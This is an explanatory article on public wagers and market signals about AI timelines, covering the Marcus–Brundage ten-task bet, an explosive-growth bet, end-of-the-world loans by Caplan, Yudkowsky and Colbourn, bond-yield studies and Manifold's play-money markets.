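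Accepting the bet wouldn't have proved much, either. If Musk privately gave AGI by 2029 only a 10% chance, an even-odds bet of $500,000 would have cost him $400,000 on average. Marcus suspects that Musk makes his forecasts to drive up his companies' share prices. If so, Tabarrok's tax on bullshit would hardly deter him, because $400,000 would be a trivial price for looking sincere.

A large offer that goes unanswered is weak evidence of how much the challenger would stake, because a challenger who expects no answer risks little by making it. A reader of Marcus's 2024 letter joked about joining in for $50 million, "VC cash only." When Marcus found an opponent in Brundage, he staked $2,000, a fiftieth of his first offer to Musk. The smaller stake doesn't mean he was bluffing earlier, since Musk could have accepted and Brundage isn't a billionaire.

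Public offers to bet attract attention. Marcus's newsletter got close to 10,000 views within a couple of hours of his first offer. DeBoer, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, said he was betting because it was "the only way to get anybody to take skepticism seriously anymore."

Musk's silence is also not evidence of who would have won. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* listed a related question about the 2022 tests, and forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would pass more than two of them before 2030. At even odds, that would have made Musk's side of the $500,000 bet worth $460,000 on average. However, he would probably have lost the 2024 bet. *2025 in AI predictions*, by Jessica Taylor, who reviews AI predictions every year, rated his forecast for 2025 "mostly false," but added that AI's uneven abilities made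 it hard to judge.

Musk didn't bet, so he had nothing to settle, whereas Barnett and Litt had to announce that they had lost. Musk moved his date from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027, and Marcus complains that most journalists reported the new forecast without mentioning the old one. The 2022 challenge did produce specific tests that other people could forecast, and the bet with Brundage reused four of the five.

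### Ten tasks, eight to win

Brundage had worked at OpenAI for six years, most recently as senior adviser on readiness for AGI. On 30 December 2024, he and Marcus published their terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage wins if AI systems can perform at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, summarize it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters.
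2. Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer questions about plot and motives that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of the length and quality of New York Times obituaries, without obvious hallucinations (made-up claims).
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
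6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking with a non-expert, again without gluing together existing libraries.
7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and nonfiction, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays, with little or no human involvement.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, with little or no human involvement.
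10. Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that software can check.

They left out cooking and other physical tasks because advances in hardware are hard to predict and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general. But an AGI could still fall short of eight, because some of the tasks, such as writing a prize-winning book, are beyond most people. Brundage can miss only two tasks, so he loses if AI fails at the books, the screenplays and the discoveries, even if it does everything else on the list. A loss for Brundage would therefore be much weaker evidence about AGI than a win.

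Readers noticed how hard the list was. One told Marcus that he had probably gotten a good deal, and another asked to join his side even if the threshold dropped to six or seven. The terms of the 2022 bet with Musk had been much easier to meet. An AI that could handle films, novels and proofs would have won that bet for Musk, but would score only three out of ten in this one.

### How sure each man had to be

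If AI can do fewer than eight tasks, Brundage donates $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If it can do eight or more, Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Brundage breaks even if the probability of AI doing eight or more is 20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000), or about 91%.

Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even, which is high for a list like this. If the tasks were independent and equally difficult, AI would need about an 89% chance on each to have a 91% chance of doing at least eight. If Brundage were instead certain of every task except the books, screenplays and discoveries, he would need at least one of those three. With an independent 55% chance on each, he would roughly break even (1 − 0.45³ ≈ 91%).

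He made similarly bold forecasts in 2025. According to Taylor, he predicted, "very roughly," something "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027. He also said that AI capable of causing a very serious incident, with hundreds of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, seemed likely to arrive by the end of 2025. Taylor judged the second forecast likely false.

The odds are much weaker evidence of what Marcus believes, because he comes out ahead on average if his chance of winning is above 9%. Marcus and Brundage later explained in a note that the odds reflected Brundage's strong confidence, and advised readers "not to infer Gary's beliefs" from them.

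### A pledge that shrinks the stakes

The two men also pledged to donate their stakes regardless of who wins. If Brundage wins, he will still give away $20,000, but to a charity of his own choice. The outcome therefore affects only who chooses the charities, which will receive $22,000 in total either way.

Suppose Brundage thinks a dollar does 80% as much good at Marcus's favorite charity as at his own. If he loses, his $20,000 goes to Marcus's charity, which he would see as a $4,000 loss. If he wins, he redirects Marcus's $2,000 to his own charity, which he would value at an extra $400. The ratio is still 10 to 1, so he breaks even at a 91% chance of winning, but the stakes are a fifth of their apparent size. If both men would have picked the same charity, neither has any money at stake.

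Marcus and Brundage wrote that the pledge captured the spirit of the bet, which was to contribute to public discussion through concrete predictions. The pledge also removes most of the financial penalty for overconfidence. Giving away $20,000 shows that Brundage is generous and takes public forecasting seriously, but it doesn't show how confident he is, because he would give the same amount if he privately thought his chance was 50%. He mainly risks his reputation, since he publicly accepted odds that made sense only if he was very sure.

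### Judgment by panel

Marcus and Brundage must agree on a panel of other people to judge the bet. The judges can consult anyone they like and take months to decide. They will rule on whether each task was technically feasible by the deadline with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. A task can therefore count in Brundage's favor even if no company has attempted it. Brundage can't win with ten completely separate systems, but developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree.

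This discretion solves a problem that Barnett and Besiroglu faced when developers stopped publishing results on one of their benchmarks. It also requires the judges to decide what an AI could have done, which is harder than checking what it did. Forecasters must predict the judges' opinions as well as AI progress, as traders did in the Olympiad market. The published terms don't specify whether the judges must be unanimous, or what happens if Marcus and Brundage can't agree on a panel.

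### Tasks that judges can test

The proof-conversion task has the clearest test. After Litt raised concerns about the original wording, he and Davis discussed a less demanding version. The judges would select 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and the AI would have to convert all of them. The proofs would rely only on theorems and definitions that were already in formal libraries or a limited amount of further reading away from them. A system that succeeds on 95% of papers would have a 36% chance of converting all 20. This test is far stricter than the one in Alexander's bet, which allowed ten attempts per prompt, a rule Marcus had criticized.

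The proof task in Brundage's bet still looks like one of the likeliest for AI to complete. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. An AI that can do this is clearly good at working with formal proofs, but Claude started from a proof already written as code, whereas Brundage's task starts from one in ordinary mathematical prose.

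Judges could also test reading comprehension with newly published novels. At the end of 2025, Taylor thought AI could perhaps pass, and forecasters on Metaculus had given it a 99% chance of reading a novel and reliably answering questions about it by 2030. To grade answers about a novel or film, the judges would first have to agree on the right ones, and a film's meaning can be open to dispute. One reader of Marcus and Brundage asked whether the killer in *No Country for Old Men* murders the hero's wife, which the film doesn't show. Marcus replied that if he were a judge, he would accept "hard to say" with considerations on each side. Another reader insisted that the killer's glance at his shoes settles it, and that an AI that missed this was certainly not AGI.

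Judges can easily check whether the cases cited in a legal brief exist, but a reader pointed out that the terms don't specify how often the AI must succeed. Suppose a system invents a case in one brief out of 50. It has a 98% chance of passing if the judges ask for one brief, but only 36% if they ask for 50. The same applies to factual errors in obituaries. Judges would also have to decide whether a brief is persuasive or an obituary engaging, though lawyers and editors make such decisions routinely.

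The coding task is harder to settle than it sounds, because testing can't prove that a large program has no bugs. A reader also objected that the number of lines is a poor measure of difficulty. A compiler is much harder to write than a copy of the blogging platform Substack, and 10,000 lines in one programming language can express hundreds of times as much logic as in another.

For video games, judges could choose new releases and compare an AI with people playing for the first time. Finishing a famous old game wouldn't be enough, because the AI might have learned from published guides.

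### Tasks that depend on taste

No comparable test exists for Pulitzer-caliber books or Oscar-caliber screenplays. One reader suggested mixing AI texts with human ones and asking judges to tell them apart. The AI would pass if the judges grouped one of its texts with the award winners. This would stop judges from marking a book down because a machine wrote it. But a book can seem human without deserving a prize, and a company could submit hundreds of texts and need only one to pass.

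Most of the evidence suggests that AI is a long way from either. Mowshowitz is enthusiastic about AI's mathematics, but in late November 2026 he wrote that AIs "remain remarkably bad" at writing. *hurtling through 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets a more modest storytelling test. From a one-paragraph prompt, an AI must make an original text adventure with ten hours of play as good as the admired *Counterfeit Monkey*, or a visual novel better than another named game. The post reports that two leading AI models, Sol and Fable, agreed that AI had clearly not met this standard.

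Scientific discovery is partly testable, because other scientists can check whether a result is true and new. But they may need years to decide whether it shifted a paradigm, and the panel will have only months. This is probably Brundage's best chance among the three hardest tasks. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #191* that 58% of Anthropic's staff expected Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027, and he thought they should have been almost unanimous. The staff were judging their own company's product, and the figure doesn't measure how sure they were.

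Most of the dramatic results so far have been in mathematics. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that OpenAI's October release included solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems. OpenAI's Pro-level setup used an average of three hours of computing per question, which should fit easily within the bet's $1 million limit. The judges would still have to decide whether solving known problems counts as changing a paradigm, and whether mathematics counts as science when it has no Nobel Prize. If they considered the Riemann hypothesis, they would also have to decide whether Alpöge's guidance was "little or no human involvement."

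### Where the bet stands

In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. At those odds, and ignoring the pledge, Brundage would lose $16,260 on average (0.83 × $20,000 − 0.17 × $2,000).

Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and said he wouldn't be shocked if AI hadn't reliably solved any. Traders on Manifold at one point gave a 28% chance that an AI would solve more than four that year (*Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*). Taylor judged Marcus correct. This prediction was safer for Marcus than the main bet, because one system would have had to solve more than four tasks by itself to prove him wrong, while Brundage can combine the achievements of several systems.

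On 2 September 2026, 16 months before the deadline, Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero." He has a stake in the outcome, and Taylor had already judged AI's reading comprehension more generously. Marcus also made his count before the mathematical results of October and November. But even if the panel gave AI credit for novels and proofs, Brundage would need six more tasks, including at least one of the three hardest.

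If Brundage wins, Marcus may not accept that AGI has arrived. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a 2026 essay by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, argued that performance on individual tasks, however impressive, "is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence." That argument doesn't strictly contradict the bet, because evidence can be strong without being sufficient. The essay was also mainly about well-known benchmarks, while the panel can choose material that no AI has seen. Still, the argument would let Marcus lose the bet without giving up his position. Traders on Manifold gave a 19% chance that he would say AGI had been achieved before 2030.

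## Bets on explosive growth, a market crash and human extinction

Marcus and Brundage left the hardest questions in their bet to a panel of judges, but a much larger bet, agreed in August 2026, depends on one official statistic. Three people staked $60,000 against $240,000 that US output per person, adjusted for inflation, will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Output per person normally grows by about 2% a year, so a 15% rise usually takes about seven years.

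The economist Benjamin Moll proposed the bet on X, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. There are three separate bets, so nobody is responsible for anyone else's debts:

- William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, puts $10,000 against Moll's $40,000.
- Samuel Albanie, an AI researcher, puts $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho.
- Tom Cohen puts $25,000 against another $100,000 from Ho.

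Each believer risks $1 to win $4, which implies a probability of 20%. Ho's $200,000 is ten times what Brundage put up, and Ho hasn't pledged to give it away whatever happens.

### What counts as 15% growth

Moll added a clause to exclude recoveries from recessions. The bet compares output per person in each quarter with the highest level it had reached at least a year earlier. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 in a slump and climbed back to 100 a year later, it would have grown by nearly 18% in that year. The believers still would not win, because output per person would have to reach 115.

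MacAskill added a clause that only human beings count as population. Without it, if statisticians started counting AI systems as people, a country with equal numbers of AIs and humans would seem to have half its true output per person, and the believers could lose during the boom they had predicted. Even with the clause, if a catastrophe killed one American in seven without reducing total output, output per survivor would rise by about 17%, and the believers would win without any growth in total output.

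The believers win as soon as the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes a qualifying figure. Otherwise the skeptics win in early 2034, when the bureau first publishes an estimate for the last quarter of 2033. If a figure falls within half a percentage point of the threshold, the parties wait for the bureau's third estimate, and they ignore any later revision.

The losers pay in August 2026 dollars, adjusted for consumer prices. Without this adjustment, 3% annual inflation would reduce the value of the skeptics' $60,000 to about $48,000 by early 2034. The parties also chose not to put the stakes in escrow with a third party. This lets them keep their money invested for seven years, but the winners must trust the losers to pay. Under the terms, the bet is "an honor commitment backed by reputation."

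Economic growth is much closer to what these people disagree about than the exam scores in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet were. But growth would have to jump suddenly to reach the 15% threshold. If output per person grew by 10% a year, five times the usual rate, it would quadruple in 15 years, and the believers would still lose.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy, could win his bet with Caplan on a slower boom. As Caplan sets out the terms, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output plausibly reaches four times its 2024 level by the end of 2044, or falls to half that level. Otherwise he pays $1,000, so he breaks even if his chance of winning is about 17%. Quadrupling in 20 years takes growth of only about 7% a year. Caplan also promises to count production that official statistics might leave out, such as AIs building things in outer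 space. Moll and MacAskill gave up that flexibility so that a number neither of them controls would settle their bet.

### When winning is worth less than it seems

Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters less to a richer person. In a common version of this assumption, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who has become twice as rich. If MacAskill's side won after becoming only 15% richer, their $4 would be worth about $3.48 to them, and they would need a 22% chance of winning to break even, instead of 20%. They would need a 33% chance if they had become twice as rich, and 71% if they had become ten times as rich. The growth bet limits this problem by paying out after the first extraordinary year.

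MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, so his own wealth matters less. But if he wins, explosive growth will already have begun, and the donation may come too late to do much good.

Betting on human extinction is even harder, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. Karnofsky's bet covers a catastrophe that halves world output, but the stakes are void if either man dies first. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* makes the same point about insurance, and adds that only the AIs could pay claims after an AI takeover.

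A bet on human extinction can work if the skeptic pays the pessimist first. The pessimist can spend the money before any extinction, and repays a larger sum if humanity survives to an agreed date.

### Caplan pays Yudkowsky in advance

In January 2017 Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky will repay $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan (2017) published the terms, which Yudkowsky wrote. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth. He also wins if a person deliberately uses an AI under their control to destroy the world, because Yudkowsky was betting only on AI that escapes human control. The debt passes to Yudkowsky's main heir if the heir inherits more than $200 from him.

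Whether Yudkowsky gains depends on his chance of having to repay and on how much he prefers money now to money later. Economists measure that preference with a discount rate. At a rate of 5%, $105 next year is worth $100 today. If p is his probability of extinction and r is his discount rate after inflation, he breaks even when

100 = (1 − p) × 200 / (1 + r)¹³

At a 2% discount rate, p is about 35%. At 5%, it is only about 6%. Yudkowsky's acceptance of the bet could therefore mean that he thought extinction was fairly likely, or that he thought it was unlikely and wanted $100 in 2017. Shorter loans reveal more:

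| Personal discount rate | Break-even chance of extinction, 13-year loan | Same, 4-year loan |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% |
| 10% | None needed | 27% |

Caplan's side of the bet is also weak evidence of how likely he thinks extinction is. If he could have earned 1% a year after inflation elsewhere, lending to Yudkowsky was a better deal unless he thought the chance of extinction was above about 43%. He considers the danger fanciful, but someone who found it quite plausible could have made the same loan. Caplan wrote that he was primarily betting that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years.

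The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how this differed from any other loan, since he wouldn't have to repay his mortgage if the world ended either. He thought the bet made sense only as a way for two prominent people to put predictions on record. Another commenter noted that Caplan also risked Yudkowsky not paying.

Yudkowsky explained that he wanted to exploit "Bryan's amazing bet-winning ability" by having Caplan bet on the world's survival. Yudkowsky had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump, while Caplan kept winning. Yudkowsky warned that the bet didn't necessarily represent a strong view about the date, but he admitted that readers might learn something from the fact that he chose survival to 2030 as the most he could reasonably ask for.

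A smaller bet is better evidence of what Yudkowsky thinks. A commenter said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky would owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody built a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals and the world survived. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky would break even on average if the chance of that were 1%. He could consider this so unlikely because he thinks such an AI would almost certainly destroy the world, or because he doubts that anyone will build one.

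### Colbourn's two loans

Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI, made a similar bet in 2024 for much more money. Vasco Grilo, who now gives mainly to animal welfare, sent €10,000 to PauseAI at Colbourn's request. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they will owe Grilo, or an organization he chooses, €20,000 adjusted for inflation.

Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and gave it a 90% chance of causing doom. Grilo put the annual risk of human extinction at about one in ten million. He expected shares to return 5% a year after inflation, so he calculated that the bet was worthwhile if he had at least a 60% chance of getting paid. Someone much closer to Colbourn's view, who put the chance of extinction at 30%, could therefore also have taken Grilo's side if they fully trusted Colbourn to pay.

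Colbourn also said $10,000 would do far more good at PauseAI in 2024 than $19,000 would at the end of 2027. On that valuation, the loan was worth taking even if he put the chance of extinction at only 5%.

Readers told Colbourn he could do better with an ordinary loan, which one estimated would cost about €15,000 to repay after four years. He replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no steady income, and that loans against his cryptocurrency cost around 10% a year. But he said his main motive was to show how serious he was and to challenge people who were sure the danger was distant. One critic thought it slightly bad to make money-losing bets that looked like statements of belief while hoping to recover the loss in publicity.

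Many readers offered to take Grilo's side, one of them for a six-figure sum, but it was hard to guarantee that Colbourn would pay. A lender could ask him to lock up €20,000 as security, but then he would have less to spend in the meantime than if he had never borrowed. A house would work better because he could go on using it, but he had heard that a court might not enforce such a contract. He offered his reputation instead, which he said he valued more than the sums involved. A lender would therefore have to trust that Colbourn cares about his reputation in 2028 even though he expects the world to end.

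Two years later, Colbourn made a smaller bet on Caplan's terms. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying him $250 in exchange for $500, adjusted for inflation, on 1 January 2030. Repayment would double Caplan's money in less than four years, a return of at least 19% a year. The bet is better evidence of Colbourn's beliefs than the 2017 bet is of Yudkowsky's, because at a 5% discount rate Colbourn breaks even only if the chance of extinction is about 39%. But $250 is a trivial amount to borrow, and Colbourn's main motive for his first bet was publicity.

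### Grilo's other offers

In January 2025, Grilo offered a bet in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* to people whose timelines were much shorter than the median AI expert's. He has repeated versions of the offer under other people's forecasts, for up to $10,000, and invites the forecasters to find terms that both sides would prefer to investing their money or taking out a loan.

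One respondent thought $10,000 might be too little to be worth the trouble but suggested terms anyway, including a 4.5% interest rate. Grilo wanted a higher rate because he expected shares to return about 10% a year. They also struggled to define the event to bet on. Grilo thought they disagreed about the chance that AI would automate more than 99% of some kind of work, but he thought this might be hard to check. He considered using US unemployment instead and gave less than a one-in-three chance that it would exceed 8% in 2027, but someone who expected AGI soon could easily agree with that estimate.

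Skeptics also turn down these loans. One person who put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1% refused to lend to a stranger in another country who might never repay. That refusal isn't evidence about their timeline, and neither is a pessimist's refusal to borrow when a bank offers a lower rate.

### Cowen's challenge to short the market

Cowen thinks pessimists should trade in financial markets, where they don't need to find a willing skeptic. If they are right, he argues, signs of disaster should affect prices before the disaster happens, and their early profits would make their warnings more credible. He has suggested buying puts, which give the owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price and so gain value when the market falls.

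The potential profits are large. Suppose a share index stands at 100 and a one-year put option with a strike price of 70 costs 50 cents. If the index falls to 40, the put pays $30. Someone who gives that crash a 5% chance would expect to collect $1.50 for every 50 cents spent. A post on Overcoming Bias similarly argued years ago that anyone who thought markets underestimated huge disasters should expect to profit from options. One reader asked for an example that a person of ordinary means could buy. Another looked up real put prices and found that they did not match the tiny probabilities in the post at all.

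The blog Strange Loop Canon describes two common replies to Cowen. Some pessimists say they did act on their beliefs by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and got rich. Others say they can't act on theirs, because markets don't price unforeseeable events. Buying Nvidia shares is good evidence that the first group expected rapid progress, but it doesn't show that they expected a catastrophe, because an optimist would have bought the same shares.

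Cowen's challenge has a weakness. Many pessimists expect AI to become extremely profitable before it becomes deadly, so they should expect share prices to rise for years and any puts bought in those years to expire worthless. Any fall would come late, and perhaps too suddenly for anyone to collect on a put.

In another reply, Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, estimated that American shares would be worth about 20 times next year's earnings to someone who expects doom, which is roughly their actual price. To use invented numbers, if investors want an 8% return, expect earnings to grow by 5% a year, and put the annual chance of extinction at 2%, shares are worth 1 / (0.08 − 0.05 + 0.02) = 20 times earnings. A pessimist could therefore consider the market fairly priced. But investors who see no extinction risk and want a 10% return would value shares the same, so we can't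 tell from the price which investors are setting it.

Pessimists can trade on dangers milder than extinction. Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that fear of AI-enabled hacking had helped to more than double the security firm CrowdStrike's share price in six months. It suggested that a worried investor could buy insurance against defaults by regional banks, which may be easier to hack or defraud than large ones. These trades would pay off if AI caused a wave of crime that left the financial system working, so profits from them would be much stronger evidence for a warning about hacking than for one about extinction.

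### Betting on an AI crash

Some investors who think AI is overhyped have also bet on their view. To short a company's shares, they borrow and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. In February 2026 Mint's *Skeptical investors are hunting for ways to short the AI frenzy* described hedge funds betting against Nvidia, the cloud company Oracle and the debt of large technology firms. But investors had shorted only slightly more than 2% of Oracle's shares, compared with an average of 3.6% for companies in the S&P 500 index.

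The low figure leaves out skeptics who thought the shares were overpriced but found shorting them too risky. Someone who shorts a $100 share can make at most $100, but loses $200 if the price triples. A skeptic can be right that AI companies will never earn back what they spend and still go broke before the price falls. Mark Spiegel, who runs a New York hedge fund, shorted Nvidia because he thought its customers would inevitably cut their spending. He gave up after a small loss but didn't change his mind. A strategist told Mint that he lacked the "cojones" to try.

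A crash also wouldn't show who was right about AI timelines. Share prices could fall because competition wiped out profits while the technology kept improving, or because interest rates rose.

### What interest rates should reveal

The best attempt to infer AI timelines from markets uses bonds. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that expecting either explosive growth or human extinction should raise long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation). People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or dead, so borrowers must offer higher rates to attract savings. Share prices are harder to interpret because a boom and extinction could push them in opposite directions. Even a boom might lower share prices, if higher interest rates reduced the present value of future profits by more than growth raised it.

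The standard formula for the real interest rate is

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here ρ is people's impatience, δ is the annual chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The rate is 3% when ρ is 1%, δ is zero, γ is 1 and g is 2%. It would be 31% if g were 30% a year, the level the three economists use to define a transformative boom.

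Investors who think a boom is merely possible would push rates up much less. A bond that promises $100 in 20 years, after inflation, and costs $67 returns 2% a year. If investors thought there was a 50% chance that money would be worthless by then, because everyone was either dead or immensely rich, they would pay only about $34 for the bond, and its return would rise to 5.6%. With a 10% chance, the return would rise only to about 2.5%. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident of either extreme, but investors might still see a 10% chance, because many other things move rates by half a percentage point.

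In January 2023 Chow and colleagues concluded from low real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly wrong. They later supported the link between real rates and growth with data from inflation-linked bonds in the US, Britain, Canada and Australia, where higher real rates tended to precede faster growth. They acknowledged that this was only a correlation and that the data points overlapped.

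### Why investors might not correct the rate

One objection is that investors have little reason to correct interest rates that are too low. When a share is underpriced, a few well-funded traders can buy it and profit. But someone who thinks extinction is near can respond mainly by saving less, and perhaps tens of millions of people would have to do so before world interest rates moved. A commenter on the economists' appendix about stock prices added that no analyst gets paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

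This objection is strong if investors realize the truth only at the last moment. But if opinion shifts a decade early, someone who has shorted the $67 bond can buy it back at $34 and have years to enjoy the profit. Cowen's challenge also depends on other people changing their minds in time. Shapira apparently finds this version harder to answer, since he titled a segment of his podcast "Interest Rates: Where Cowen Has Me."

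Caplan asks why pessimists don't borrow massively to enjoy the final years, and says he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. Some, like Colbourn, can't get the loans. For others, borrowing is less attractive than it sounds. Someone who borrows at 6% for ten years will owe $1.79 for every dollar borrowed if the world survives. If they put the chance of extinction within that time at 30%, they expect to repay about $1.25 on average. A sensible person with that belief might borrow somewhat more than usual but wouldn't risk everything they own.

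Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises another objection, which is that the effect on interest rates depends on the kind of growth AI brings. If AI produces more of what people already buy, a future dollar is worth less to them. If it produces something new that they badly want, such as a treatment for aging, they may save more to afford it, and rates could fall as transformative AI approaches.

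### Yields fell when new models came out

The theory predicts that news of faster AI progress will raise long-term interest rates, but the evidence so far suggests that it lowers them. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. At some maturities, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks.

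The economists also checked whether each release had made Metaculus forecasters expect AGI sooner or later. Yields fell mainly around the releases that brought the forecast date closer. Changes around the other releases were smaller and could easily have been chance. The pattern did not depend on any three releases, and its direction stayed the same when the economists controlled for other economic news. The 2025 version of the study had found the pattern in 17 releases.

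In the simplest version of their model, an average release lowered either investors' expectations of annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points or their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Neither change is what one would expect from good news about AI progress. The second explanation is also awkward because, if all 30 declines were permanent and added up, investors must have started with an estimate of at least a 3% annual chance of extinction or unlimited abundance, then lowered it with each new model.

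Yields could also fall while hopes of growth rise. The gains from AI might go to shareholders, leaving the households that buy safe bonds worse off, or to wealthy people who save most of what they get. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, questions whether lower yields mean investors expect less growth. In related work, Kung and colleagues propose that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

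According to Andrews and Farboodi, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up to the 2025 version, found that bond yields fell when companies released models they kept under their own control but rose when developers published models for anyone to download. That difference would fit the idea that AI affects bonds partly through who receives the profits. It makes yields a poor guide to AI timelines, because an investor whose expected date for AGI stayed the same could still buy bonds after a closed release and sell them after an open one.

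## Manifold and the Manifest gatherings in Berkeley

People can bet directly on AI timelines on Manifold, the play-money site that hosted the markets on the Olympiad and on Litt's papers. Bond yields, by contrast, depend on too much besides AI for anyone to infer a timeline from them. Many Manifold users work at AI companies, and since 2023 Manifold has hosted a yearly gathering in Berkeley called Manifest. The site and the gathering are therefore good places to look for evidence of whether public betting corrects what people in the Bay Area believe about AI.

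### The person who asks the question settles it

Anyone can write a question on Manifold. New users get 1,000 mana for free and can buy more at roughly a cent each, but they can't turn it back into cash. A "yes" share pays 1 mana if the event happens. Traders can leave standing offers, called limit orders, for others to accept. When no offer fits, they trade with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and raises it as people buy. A question therefore has a price even if only three people bet on it, and one of them can move that price a long way.

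According to Manifold's FAQ, whoever writes a question also resolves it and is "free to use their judgment." Moderators step in only in exceptional cases. Authors who resolve questions fairly gain followers and attract more traders, and the company relies mainly on this to keep them honest. Letting authors decide means people can bet on matters that no official source will report, such as whether Litt thinks a paper is good enough for the *Annals*. But two questions about AGI with the same deadline can have quite different prices just because traders expect one author to be stricter.

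Users can also collect mana without forecasting well. Someone who bets every day soon earns 25 mana a day for the streak, or about 9,000 a year. Writing a question earns 100 mana a week, and recruiting a friend earns 1,000. *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, by a user who had bet on about 400 days in a row, argues that this undermines the theory behind the site, which is that good forecasters get rich and their opinions then count for more. Some people instead get rich by asking popular questions, and some who gamble themselves into debt abandon their accounts and open new ones.

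### A short trial of cash prizes

In 2024 Manifold tried to bring in real money. Its chief executive, Stephen Grugett, told users in *Why pivot* that the site wasn't working as a business. Users had bought about $130,000 of mana in total. At the time they could donate mana to charity, and the company was on course to pay out more than $500,000 in donations, mostly from a grant.

*Manifold exploring real cash prizes* sets out a plan to give winners prize points, which they could exchange for mana or perhaps for cash. To afford this, Manifold cut its subsidies to new markets, stopped lending mana to traders, and reduced mana's donation value by 90%. Grugett admitted that the last change was "absolutely bad vibes" but thought the alternative was running out of money.

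Manifold had ended its sweepstakes trial by March 2025. In a letter to investors, it explained that it had offered prizes through a sweepstakes because federal rules then prohibited betting markets on elections and sports. Once the new administration dropped those restrictions, exchanges such as Kalshi were better able to offer the same bets for cash. Fewer people had used the sweepstakes than Manifold hoped, and the extra currency confused them. Use of the site rose for the first time in months after the trial ended.

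For a while, the site offered both play money and prizes, which would have been a good opportunity to compare the accuracy of forecasts made under each. The letter's measure of the trial's success is how many people used it.

### Why a ten-year question is hard to price

Suppose a trader thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI within ten years, and a "yes" share costs 0.40 mana. The share is worth 0.50 mana to her on average, a gain of 25%. Spread over ten years, that is only about 2% a year. If she could earn more elsewhere, she should not buy the share, even though she is sure the price is too low.

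The table shows which prices a trader would leave alone if she wanted to earn at least 5% a year.

| Her own estimate | Question resolves in one year | Question resolves in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10–14% | 6–45% |
| 50% | 48–52% | 31–69% |
| 90% | 86–90% | 55–94% |

If she thinks the chance is 10% and the price is 40%, she can buy "no" shares for 0.60 that are worth 0.90 to her. Her expected gain is 50%, but that is only about 4% a year, so she doesn't bother.

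The ranges also lean toward 50% because, as *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* explains, locked-up money pushes low prices up and high prices down. The post cites a market that put a 3% chance on Jesus returning in 2026. In markets on AI timelines, a milestone that traders consider unlikely within ten years can be priced near 50%, which makes AI seem closer than they believe it is, while one they consider nearly certain can look doubtful, which makes AI seem further away.

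Traders have reason to be impatient with mana even though no bank pays interest on it, because mana committed until 2036 can't be used to bet on next week's election. One regular user with about 121,000 mana apparently made about 4,000 a month, or roughly 40% a year, much of it with borrowed mana. A trader who can earn that on short-term questions, and who thinks AGI within ten years is a 50% chance, would do better not to bet on AGI at any price from 2% to 98%.

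Private bets avoid the problem if both sides keep their money until the end, as Moll and MacAskill did in their bet on explosive growth.

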